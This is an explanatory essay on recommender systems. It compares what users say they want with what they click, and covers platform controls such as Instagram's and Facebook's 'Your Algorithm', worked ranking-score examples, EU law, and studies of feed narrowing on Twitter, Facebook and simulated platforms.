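Ruth may not have had a number in mind until someone asked, much as the lawyer in Brown's example did not want to paint until she was asked about her career. Brown takes the idea of constructed preferences from the psychologist Paul Slovic. In a well-known type of experiment, people choose between a bet with a likely small win and one with an unlikely large win. Many choose the likely small win, but put a higher price on the other bet when asked what each is worth. If they were looking up a stored preference, they would presumably rank the bets the same way both times. Ruth might similarly pick the history essay when a survey shows it beside the divorce clip, which looks trivial by comparison, yet score the clip higher when she sees each alone.

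The wording of a question matters even when people know what they think. Ruth could honestly say that she did not enjoy the mortgage guide, that it was worth her time, and that she doesn't want to see more like it. A platform that replaced one of these questions with another would be measuring something different, even if it still called the result satisfaction. Stray and colleagues make a similar point about letting users vote on what a system should value. Somebody still has to decide what goes on the ballot, so the designers cannot hand over all the value judgements. More careful methods of eliciting preferences, such as long series of choices between two options, require a lot of effort from participants.

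Survey numbers also look more exact than they are. Said and colleagues repeat the engineer Xavier Amatriain's 2011 complaint that star ratings only give an order, but developers treat the gaps between the stars as equal. Suppose two people each give a running video four stars, while one gives the essay two stars and the other gives it five. The video wins with an average of 4 to the essay's 3.5. But the ratings don't show how much better five stars is than four. If the person who gave the essay five stars would have given it eight on a longer scale, the essay would win by 5 to 4.

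Questions about the future require a forecast, and psychologists have often found that people overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect their feelings. Forecasts about films seem to be much better, since MovieLens members' guesses predicted their later ratings better than the machine signals did. Those members had presumably seen many similar films. Ruth has never been a patient reader of history, so she has much less experience on which to base a forecast of how she would like being one.

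Survey results can also be skewed by who chooses to answer. Suppose that 1,000 people watch a video, and half are glad they did. If 10% of the glad viewers respond to a survey, but only 2% of the others do because most of them have closed the app in annoyance, the platform gets 50 favourable answers and 10 unfavourable ones. It will conclude that 83% of viewers were glad. Surveying more people at the same response rates would make the platform more confident in that figure, but no more accurate.

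### Is a stated ideal a commitment or a pose?

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, is a particular worry for questions about ideals. Making the survey anonymous helps if Ruth wants to impress a researcher, but it helps less if she wants to think well of herself.

If Ruth is only pretending to be interested in history, she will be annoyed when the platform shows her more of it. If she is committed to it, she should be willing to give something up for it, as people in the screen-time experiment did when they kept binding limits on their own phones. Failing such a test is much weaker evidence that someone lacks the commitment, because Frankfurt's unwilling addict would fail it every day. What she does after a lapse may be more informative. Suppose her "more history" setting expires after a month in which she mostly watched gossip. She probably meant it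 if she turns the setting back on, but probably didn't if she is relieved that it expired.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid social desirability bias by not asking direct questions. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in late 2024. In a survey beforehand, each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would like in their ideal feed. The researchers did not tell them that some posts came from reliable sources and others from conspiracy or highly partisan pages. Participants gave significantly more coins to the reliable sources, but did not engage with them significantly more.

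Several interviewees described the gap in their own words. One had liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more. Another complained that the platform pushed popular things, which "isn't necessarily what I want". They tended to blame the ranking, saying controversy attracts engagement and platforms make money from it. One said the interview had made them realize that the "For You" page did not always show things they cared about or agreed with.

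In the interview, participants built a news feed from 15 posts for one of three fictional people, such as a politically undecided 18-year-old, and explained their decisions. Most put accuracy and a balance of viewpoints ahead of entertainment. Kim and colleagues found that the participants' feeds resembled a ranking of the posts by their original engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. Of the four participants who were exceptions, two deliberately built a feed that would keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable, and ended up with something close to the engagement ranking. A platform could not have given those two what they sincerely wanted by copying their choices of posts.

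The study helps explain how people reason about the gap, but it can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had one and excluded four who did not. Building a feed for someone else probably reduces the pressure to look good, but it also changes the question. A person may think an 18-year-old should see both sides of an argument without wanting to see both sides herself. The engagement feed reflected the reactions of the wider Facebook audience and was not personalized, so comparisons with it do not set each participant's ideals against that participant's own behaviour. The coin task comes closer to doing so, and the coins matched the feeds people later built better than they matched the engagement ranking. This is some evidence that the answers were more than a momentary attempt to look good, although the coins were imaginary and participants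 gave up nothing real by spending them.

### From preference to welfare

Even if we could measure preferences perfectly, we would not know whether satisfying them does people any good. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the usual justification for recommenders is weak because it lacks a coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. They argue that most recommender research has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare, and that it vaguely invokes economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

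The usual justification has two steps. The first is that choices reveal preferences, and the second is that satisfying a person's preferences is good for them. It is hard to find a meaning of "preference" that supports both. If Ruth's preferences are just a summary of her choices, the first step is true by definition, but there is little reason to think that satisfying them is good for her. If they are her considered views about her own good, the second step is much more plausible, but her clicks don't reveal those views.

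A recommender may also create the preferences it seems to discover. If a platform predicts that Ruth will like gossip and shows her little else, she may come to like it, and the prediction will look accurate. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that systems trained for long-term results have an incentive to manipulate users' preferences, and that even systems trained only for the next step can cause undesirable shifts.

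Some economists try to repair the link between choice and welfare through preference purification, which means removing the effects of mistakes from people's choices to recover what they really prefer. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, describes a split between scholars who find this idea familiar and scholars who think it incoherent because it seems to assume a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. Others would judge policies by the opportunities they give people instead of by preferences, which for a feed might mean the freedom to switch between rankings. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, grants that preference-based approaches have serious problems but argues that opportunity-based ones do no better.

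A designer's best reply is probably to claim only that preferences are evidence about welfare. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats them this way, without holding that welfare consists in satisfying them. Similarly, a doctor can use a thermometer to assess health without defining health as a temperature of 37 degrees. On this view, clicks, survey answers and the limits people set for themselves are all evidence, but each can mislead in different ways. If a change to the feed improves all three measures, it has probably helped.

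Designers can also make the comparison more exact. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes asking whether a person who follows a suggestion of where to go will be better off than with her next-best alternative. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, measured people's preferences before showing them any recommendations. When the algorithm was designed to serve only the user's own utility, people chose options with a higher expected value. Because the measurement came first, the algorithms could not have shaped the preferences it recorded. A platform that Ruth has used for ten years has no measurement of what she preferred before she saw its recommendations.

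This reply works less well when the evidence conflicts. A doctor can discount a strange temperature reading because she has other ways to tell whether a patient is ill, and some idea of what illness is. If Ruth's clicks go up and her satisfaction goes down, the designer needs a reason to believe one over the other. According to Thoma (2020), many welfare economists start by deferring to a person's own views about what is good for her. That seems a sensible default, and it would favour Ruth's considered answers over her clicks. It is also a substantive view about which preferences count, the kind of view Khosrowi and Beck say the field has failed to state. Adopting it makes the quality of the answers matter a great deal.

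## How do stated interests enter recommender systems today?

What users say they want affects recommendations only after engineers turn it into a filter, a term in the ranking formula or a training example for a model. Large platforms collect these stated preferences through buttons on individual posts, satisfaction surveys, topic menus, and requests that users type in their own words. Typed requests are the newest of these methods. Meta added them to Instagram, Threads and Facebook between December 2025 and October 2026.

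### Buttons and surveys

A "not interested" button usually has a definite effect on a post or its author and a vaguer effect on similar content. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that hiding a post removes it permanently and helps to limit similar posts. Another Instagram control blocks everything from the post's author, and the system will then "attempt to demote similar content".

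When a user presses Show Less on a post, the system has to guess which other posts the user would count as similar. Meta (2022) gave the example of someone who presses it on a cousin's post about a new convertible, and may be tired of either the cousin or cars. In December 2025, Facebook began letting users say why they disliked a post, according to Meta's *Making it Easier to Create, Discover, and Share Content on Facebook* (2025). Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Facebook began rolling out follow-up questions after a user presses "Interested" or "Not interested".

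According to Meta's 2022 account of Facebook's Show More and Show Less buttons, a person might use them once a month but like or comment on posts every day. Facebook therefore had far fewer presses than likes to learn from, so its engineers trained their model in two steps. The model first learned to predict what users would like or share, which gave it a numerical description of each person's tastes and of each post. The engineers then used the button presses to adjust those descriptions.

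The engineers also had to change what counted as a negative example. Models that predict likes normally use posts the user ignored. For a button that hardly anyone presses, such a model would predict almost no presses for most people, and its predictions would barely affect the ranking. They instead used Show More as the positive example and Show Less as the negative one. The resulting model estimates which button a person would choose if she pressed one.

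That model can make a prediction for Ruth even if she has never pressed either button, using her other activity and the presses of people with similar histories. This lets a small number of answers inform predictions for many more users, but the prediction isn't something Ruth has said. If she wants less gossip and most people with her viewing history want more, the model's prediction will probably be wrong until she presses the button herself.

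Platforms use satisfaction surveys in a similar way. In a 2021 blog post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering at YouTube, explained that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never see a survey, so YouTube trained a model on the responses it received to predict how everyone else would answer. In the ranking formula, this would add a term for the probability that Ruth would give a video four or five stars if asked. That term could help distinguish clips she enjoyed from those that merely held her attention, but it would not measure whether she wants to be someone who enjoys that kind of clip.

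### Menus and written requests

A topic menu lets users state a preference about a whole subject. TikTok has a Manage Topics menu and keyword filters. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, points out that TikTok says its topic controls do not eliminate a subject entirely, so turning a topic down only makes it rarer.

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a menu, Your Algorithm, that starts with a summary of the topics the system has inferred the user cares about most. She can type in others that she wants to see more or less of. Instagram launched the menu in the United States in December 2025 for Reels, its short videos, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. A single change now applies to all three. A recommended post may carry a label such as "From Running" to show which interest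 produced it. Instagram gives no end date for a choice and does not explain what happens if the user's behaviour later contradicts it.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces a June 2026 essay in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explains why such menus have become possible. Ranking systems have long represented each post as a set of coordinates, with similar posts close together, but people could not read the coordinates. A large language model can name a cluster of posts in ordinary words, such as "men's fashion", so users can see what the system has inferred about them and correct it. Mosseri acknowledges that in feeds full of recommendations, the system learned from what people tapped and watched but gave them little chance to say what they wanted.

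On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can make temporary requests to change their feeds. In February, Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced that users could write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and say what they wanted to see more or less of. The request would change their feed for three days, and anyone who reposted it would get the same change. In June, Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026) announced a private version, Your Algo, with a choice of one, three or seven days. Privacy probably affects the quality of the answers, since Ruth might ask for posts about the Thirty Years' War in front of her followers but ask for posts about the divorce in private.

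A request on Threads can also have effects after it expires. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, explains that the app labels posts it shows because of a request. If the user engages with many of them, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing her such posts. Hayes adds that Threads rejects some requests, mostly because the app doesn't allow or recommend what the user asked for, or has too few posts on the subject.

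Facebook's version of "Your Algorithm" launched on 13 October 2026 and covers the main feed and Reels. Users can describe what they want more or less of, and Meta says that recommendations adapt within the same session. The company calls it "an algorithm you can actually talk to" (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Trattner notes Meta's explanation that the system combines these instructions with its existing signals. The effect of a request therefore depends on how much weight the system gives it relative to the user's clicks.

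### What a request is worth in the score

Meta's announcements for Threads and Instagram do not include a formula, but a simple way to include a request would be to add one term to the ranking formula used earlier:

New value = old value + w × match

Here, match measures, from 0 to 1, how well an item fits what the user asked for, and w is the weight the platform gives to requests. A request to see less of something would instead give matching items a negative number. Suppose Ruth types "more history". The essay on the Thirty Years' War has a match of 1 and the divorce clip 0. Before the request, the clip was ahead by 1.49 to 0.81, so any weight above 0.68 puts the essay first, and the platform chooses 1.

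Over the next month, Ruth keeps opening gossip and scrolling past history, and the model updates its predictions. For the clip, the chance of a like rises from 0.20 to 0.30, of a comment from 0.05 to 0.08, and of a share from 0.04 to 0.06, while the expected viewing time rises from 30 seconds to 36. For the essay, the chance of a like falls from 0.05 to 0.03, the expected reading time falls from 12 seconds to 6, and nothing else changes for either item or in the rest of the system.

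| | Gossip clip | History essay | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 1.49 | 0.81 | Clip |
| Just after the request, w = 1 | 1.49 | 1.81 | Essay |
| A month later, w = 1 | 2.28 | 1.39 | Clip |
| A month later, w = 2 | 2.28 | 2.39 | Essay |

Ruth has not cancelled her request, and the platform still gives it the same weight, but her clicks now count for more. Without the request, the scores after a month would be 2.28 and 0.39, so the request's weight would have to be above 1.89 for the essay to stay first.

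A weight of 2 is enough for now, but another month of clicking on gossip could outweigh it too. To find a weight that no amount of clicking could overcome, suppose the clip lasts one minute and the model predicts with 100% probability that Ruth will like it, comment on it, share it and watch it to the end. The clip would then score 16.74. If the model also predicted with 100% probability that she would ignore the essay, the essay would score −0.17 without the request, so a weight of 17 would still put it first. But that weight would also raise nearly every other history post, however dull, and Ruth would have to scroll through all of them to reach a running video, unless re-ranking broke them up. A quota, such as one history item in every five, would keep history in her feed without letting it crowd out everything else.

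An expiring request works more like a trial. When Ruth's three days on Threads are over, w falls to zero and the essay has to compete on the predictions alone. If she has been reading the history posts, it may succeed. Her expected reading time would only have to rise from 12 seconds to just over 22, with the other original predictions unchanged. If she has been scrolling past them, the system may now predict even less interest in history than before. The design suits someone who wants to find out whether she likes a subject, but it suits Ruth less well because she already knows that she tends to scroll past history and wants help with that.

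### Trattner's case for removals that last

Christoph Trattner, who researches news recommenders, asks readers to imagine that a friend is being tested for a serious illness and that they spend two weeks reading everything about it. The results are reassuring and the readers move on, but their feed keeps showing stories about the illness because their earlier reading suggested they were interested. Trattner asks why last month's behaviour should count for more than a deliberate request made today.

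He distinguishes between training a profile through behaviour and correcting it on purpose. If the platform treats "I no longer want recommendations about this" as one more signal, the user can't tell when it will stop having an effect. He therefore argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, even if she reads a related article. In terms of the formula, a removal would be a filter applied before ranking, so no number of clicks could outweigh it. A softer "show less" could remain a weight that adapts to behaviour, provided the user knows this when she chooses it.

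A full reset does not solve this problem. Instagram offers one, but as Trattner explains, its recommendations start to personalize again from whatever the user does next. Someone who clears her history and then clicks on an alarming headline about the illness may get the old feed back. A reset also discards everything the system has learned, even though she may have wanted to correct only one inference. Trattner wants platforms to let people suspend a single inferred interest, keep the rest, and see what the system will recommend instead.

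The later clicks sometimes show a change of mind, but they are poor evidence of one, since people also click on things they dislike or are trying to give up. Someone who has changed her mind can undo the removal in a few seconds. Misclassified content is a more serious problem. A filter for gossip might also remove an essay about a royal scandal of the 1630s, and Ruth would never know she had missed it. Giving gossip a lower weight does less damage than removing it when the system misinterprets her request. Trattner accepts that topics overlap and classification will be imperfect, and proposes that platforms show users how they have interpreted a request so that users can correct mistakes.

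Lasting removals would also enforce careless requests as firmly as careful ones, such as when Ruth blocks a subject in a moment of irritation. A stated duration limits the harm, because she has to decide again when it ends. Trattner's proposal gives stated preferences more influence relative to clicks, but it does not distinguish the preferences a person endorses from the ones she entered on a whim.

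### Do the controls work, and does anyone use them?

Older tests of YouTube's buttons produced very different results. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation reported on 22,722 volunteers who had installed its browser extension, which added a button for rejecting videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group of volunteers, and none for a control group. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

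Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts to test ways of removing a topic from YouTube's recommendations. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove it. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average.

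The two studies measured different things, and YouTube may have changed its system between them, but the way the accounts behaved could explain much of the gap. Once an automated account started rejecting a topic, it gave no further signs of interest in that topic. Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as they normally would, and some of them presumably kept watching the kind of video they had rejected, as Ruth does. The automated test therefore shows what a button can do when a user's viewing is consistent with it, but not what it does for someone like Ruth, whose viewing contradicts it.

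Later studies cover Instagram and X. In September 2025, a group led by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a test of 47 Instagram safety tools for teenagers. The group judged only eight fully effective, and Meta disputed its findings. Because the tools dealt with messages and searches as well as recommendations, the result is weak evidence about topic menus in particular. Bekavac and Mayer's 2026 audit of X examined code instead of feeds, and X's public release omits some of the code, which limits what such an audit can establish. Trattner says the next step is to test corrections over time, by checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline.

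In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey, Sigerson and colleagues (2024) drew on public evidence and a workshop with experts from industry and academia. They found that people often make little use of controls over ranking, but that when they do, the results agree well with surveys about individual items and with measures of quality. They also found that using signals such as survey answers alongside engagement can improve user retention, which gives platforms a commercial reason to collect them. Low use is partly due to people not knowing about the controls. Of the 300 American YouTube users whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed.

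The newer controls may get more use, because typing a sentence is easier than searching through settings. Meta's announcements for Threads and Instagram don't include figures on how many people use them. Social Media Today predicted of Instagram's menu that "People won't use it, of course". Mosseri seems to see a problem too. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that Instagram was looking for ways to make more people aware of the menu, such as letting them open it by dragging down the home screen.

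### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates these controls mainly in Articles 27 and 38, which Trattner summarizes. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to reach and change that setting directly. Article 38 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large. For each recommender, these services must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, which means analysing personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

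Neither article gives Ruth what she asked for. Article 27 entitles her to learn that her clicks and her requests both count, but it doesn't require the platform to give her requests any particular weight. Article 38 lets her switch to a feed that isn't based on her gossip habit, but that feed won't necessarily show her more history. Neither article includes a general right to a full reset.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further. They recommend that users be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether a platform has met its duties to minors under the Act. Trattner would extend the principle of lasting effects to adults. The planned Digital Fairness Act, which includes work on unfair personalization, could do this,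 but it was still in preparation when he wrote in November 2026.

### Questions the menus leave out

Meta's *User Control* lists the ways people can shape what they see on the company's apps. They can name topics, build a feed about certain subjects or people, switch to a feed of friends' posts, or mute someone. Some simple requests are missing. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reported that Instagram users could not ask for fewer advertisements, and Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that they could not ask for more posts from accounts they already follow.

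Almost all of these controls concern what the user wants to see rather than what kind of person she wants to be. Researchers have built prototypes that ask users for more reflective preferences. Mosseri writes that Instagram is working on requests for people, moods, types of content "and more", but he does not mention requests about the user's own character. The closest that Instagram has come is probably an option to "build your 2026 algorithm" by highlighting three topics for the coming year, somewhat like a New Year's resolution. Ruth could choose history as one of her three topics, but she could not add that she wants to become more patient with long books, or that a feed full of one-minute videos about the Thirty Years' War would not help with that.

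## Does ranking by stated interests narrow what people see?

If Ruth picks history as one of her three topics for the year and the platform shows her more of it, she will see less of something else. Whether her feed becomes narrower depends on what the history replaces. Narrowing can mean that a person sees a smaller range of content or that she comes to like a smaller range, and most of the research concerns what people see. Critics usually blame narrowing on ranking by clicks, but ranking by stated interests might narrow feeds even more, because people might ask only for what they already like or agree with.

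### What Twitter users said they wanted

The most direct evidence comes from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which studied Twitter in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed and covered the screen so that they couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown.

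Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order. They said how angry, anxious, happy or sad each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also said which way the tweet leaned and whether it was hostile to the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" that one when they used Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

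Comparing the engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one controls for people's choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see anger in both feeds, so any additional anger in the engagement-ranked feed is due to the ranking.

The researchers then built a third list from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and made the ten highest-scoring tweets the stated preference timeline, breaking ties at random. This timeline shows which tweets would have ranked highest if Twitter had sorted the same tweets by people's answers, but nobody ever used it as a feed.

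In the supplement to the study's preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) also test a version that ranks hostile tweets below the tweets they tie with. The table shows how each ranking differed from the chronological feed. Differences are in standard deviations, which here measure how much chronological feeds varied between participants.

| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties |
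|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| How much people wanted the tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |
| How much people wanted the political tweets | −0.18 | +0.79 | +0.81 |

The engagement ranking was only slightly better than the chronological feed at showing people what they said they wanted, and for political tweets it was worse. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. The stated preference timeline scores very well in the last two rows, as expected, because the researchers sorted it by those same stated preferences.

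Sorting by stated preference removed most of the anger and partisanship that the engagement ranking added, but left slightly more of both than the chronological feed had. A platform that only wanted a calmer feed could have switched to chronological order, but its users would have wanted far fewer of the tweets. On the scale from −1 to 1, the average answer was 0.51 for the chronological feed and 0.89 for the stated preference timeline.

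### How the other side disappears

Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences made feeds less partisan, but almost entirely by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. Of the three timelines they compared, the one based on stated preferences had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest from the other side. Tweets attacking the reader's side became rarer, while tweets attacking her opponents hardly changed, making up 34% of political tweets under the engagement ranking and 33% under the stated preference ranking.

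An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose Ruth follows politics and her pool contains 12 political tweets, six from the engagement ranking and six from the chronological feed. The new feed has room for six. She says yes to everything from her own side and to the moderate tweets, is indifferent to a civil tweet from the other side, and says no to two tweets that insult people like her.

| | Own side, civil | Own side, hostile | Moderate | Other side, civil | Other side, hostile |
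|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indifferent | No |
| Pool of 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Engagement ranking | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Chronological feed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stated preference (on average) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Nine tweets tie for six places, so each has a two-in-three chance of getting in. Compared with the engagement ranking, hostile tweets fall from four to two and partisan tweets from five to four, so the feed has improved by both measures. But tweets from her own side rise from three to four, none from the other side remain, and the feed contains as many attacks on her opponents as before.

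Ruth never asked for a one-sided feed. She gave a reasonable answer to a separate question about each of 12 tweets, but nobody asked her what mix of views she wanted in her feed. She may even think that people ought to hear from both sides, as most of the young people in Kim and colleagues' interviews did when they built a feed for someone else.

The last row shows the effect of the tie-breaking rule. Milli and colleagues took half a point off every tweet that was hostile to its author's opponents. A hostile tweet that the reader wanted then scored 0.5, below a civil one she wanted but above anything she was indifferent to. This cut the share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents from 33% to 17%, while the average answer stayed at about 0.9. It also didn't show readers more of their own side than the engagement and chronological feeds did. The rule presumably worked because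 many people had said yes to more than the ten tweets that would fit, which left room to choose among them.

However, the rule comes from the researchers' own judgement that hostility is bad, not from users' answers. They applied that judgement wherever the answers left a choice. In Ruth's example, the rule removes the hostile tweets but does not bring back tweets from the other side.

### How far the Twitter result reaches

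The pool was very small. The two lists of ten tweets had 2.35 in common on average, so the pool typically held about 18 different tweets, and the new timeline had to keep more than half of them. The engagement ranking had also picked about half the pool. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome respectful tweets from the other side but that the pool may have contained few of them. If Ruth's pool had contained three more civil tweets from the other side, and she had wanted them, 12 tweets would have tied for the six places. On average, a quarter of her feed would then have come from her opponents, more than in the chronological feed.

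The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. The study captured each feed at a single moment, so it shows that one ranking offers a smaller political range than another, but not that anyone's range shrank over time. If users had really received the stated preference timeline, authors might have changed their posts to suit it, and users might have changed their answers.

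The question was also about individual tweets, so the result is more relevant to "show less" buttons and post surveys than to topic menus. Someone who rejects a tweet may object to its subject, tone, author or politics, and a system that learns from her answers will pick up whichever of these best predicts them. If Ruth selects "politics" from a menu, she has not told the platform which side she wants to hear from. A typed request could favor one side or not, since she might ask for fewer posts from the other party or for less shouting from everyone.

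### Race and religion on Facebook

A study of Facebook points the other way. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, started from the idea that people are more biased when they act quickly. If so, an algorithm that learns from quick reactions will favour a user's own group more than she would on reflection. They express this with a formula for the probability that someone engages with a post:

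Pr(engage) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

Here, u is how much the person values the post, g is 1 if the post comes from another group and 0 if it comes from her own, and b is her bias, which is larger when she is choosing quickly. Suppose that two posts both have a value of 1. She engages with the one from her own group 73% of the time. If she chooses slowly, with a bias of 0.1, she engages with the other one 71% of the time, but if she chooses quickly, with a bias of 0.5, the figure is 62%. An algorithm that sees only her engagement will conclude that she values the second post less. (The formula works this way only for posts with a positive value. For posts with a negative value, the same bias would make her engage more with the other group.)

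The researchers tested the idea in a laboratory experiment with 981 people, who each chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The unhurried group chose films recommended by someone like themselves 1.4 percentage points more often than other films, and the hurried group chose them 3.1 points more often. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices moved such films up 2.7 places, while one trained on the unhurried choices moved them up about one place. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, neither group's choices showed significant favouritism, but the algorithms trained on those choices still showed some.

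In the Facebook study, 662 Americans shared their screens with an interviewer over Zoom. Among the first 60 posts in their News Feed, they rated each one made by a person from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). The interviewers recorded each poster's apparent race. Among posts that people had rated equally, Facebook placed those from the user's own racial group 1.19 places higher on average. That is a small difference in a list of 60, but own-group posts in the bottom quarter of people's ratings still ranked above posts from other groups in the next quarter up.

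The researchers repeated the study with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found a gap of 1.11 places. They did not find a similar gap in either country in "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends. This fits the theory, because people reported thinking more carefully about adding friends than about reacting to posts, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

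For 104 of the Americans, Agan and colleagues also recorded the last ten posts they had liked or commented on. The share of posts from the user's own racial group was:

- 44.7% of the ten posts they rated highest
- 50.5% of the first ten posts Facebook showed them
- 59.9% of the last ten posts they had reacted to

Facebook's ranking falls between what people said and what they did. The researchers compared ratings with rankings and did not change anyone's feed, but the first figure suggests that a feed based on the ratings would have about half a post fewer in every ten from the user's own group. By this measure, it would be slightly broader.

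### Why the two studies might disagree

Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, but their own race or religion more by reflex. If so, asking people to reflect will reduce racial and religious bias but leave political bias in place. This would also fit the accounts of endorsement described earlier, since many people would defend a preference for political allies if someone challenged it, but would be ashamed to find they had been skipping their Black friends' posts.

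The studies also defined the groups differently. The Facebook study classified posts by the author's race, so a photo of a friend's new baby counted as an out-group post if the friend was of another race. The Twitter study classified tweets by what they said. People who rejected tweets from the other side were often rejecting an argument they disagreed with or an insult aimed at them, and might have been happy to see the same author's holiday photos. This difference could explain much of the contrast, even if people were no more deliberate about politics than about race.

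The pools of posts also differed. Facebook's posts came largely from friends, so users had already accepted the out-group authors among them. Twitter's engagement ranking favoured hostile tweets, which probably gave people more reason to reject the other side than a random sample of tweets would have.

Another possibility is that the Facebook participants, who answered in front of an interviewer, hid their racial preferences but felt free to admit their political ones. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 people they asked guessed it. To hide a bias, participants would also have had to keep track of their ratings for each group over dozens of posts. That makes deliberate concealment unlikely, though someone could still rate each post from another group slightly higher without keeping track.

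Researchers could separate these explanations by labelling the same posts for both the author's group and political content, and asking the same people about them. Until then, the two studies support only the limited claim that ranking by what people say they want seems to reduce narrowing they do not want, and may preserve or increase narrowing they do want.

### What happens when the system keeps learning

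Neither study followed a feed over time, but people usually worry that narrowing happens as a system learns from choices it has influenced. For example, if a recommender shows Ruth gossip and she clicks on it, the next version of the system trains on those clicks.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated this loop over two years, using real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening. Each time simulated users chose something, they followed the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves. The researchers tested eight recommenders, retrained monthly, at adoption rates from 0 to 1. The recommenders learned from behaviour, and two also used details such as users' ages and product categories, but the simulated users had no way to state what they wanted.

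The researchers measured the variety of each user's consumption with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if she has consumed all her items equally often and approaches 1 as a few items come to dominate. Over the two years, variety fell steadily in both datasets, however often users followed recommendations. Last.fm users who followed them more often still had more varied listening at the end, and some of the Amazon results showed the same pattern. But these users had also started with more variety and lost it along a similar path, so the difference at the end doesn't show that recommenders broaden people's consumption.

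Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what individuals consume. Their results also suggest that recommendations are not the only cause. At an adoption rate of 0, the simulated users ignore the recommender, so any fall in variety must come from how they choose for themselves. In those choices, 40% of the items they considered came from their own past favourites and another 40% from whatever was popular with everyone, which gives old choices an advantage. Real people may well behave similarly. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, cite earlier research as showing that people's consumption tends to narrow over time even without recommendations.

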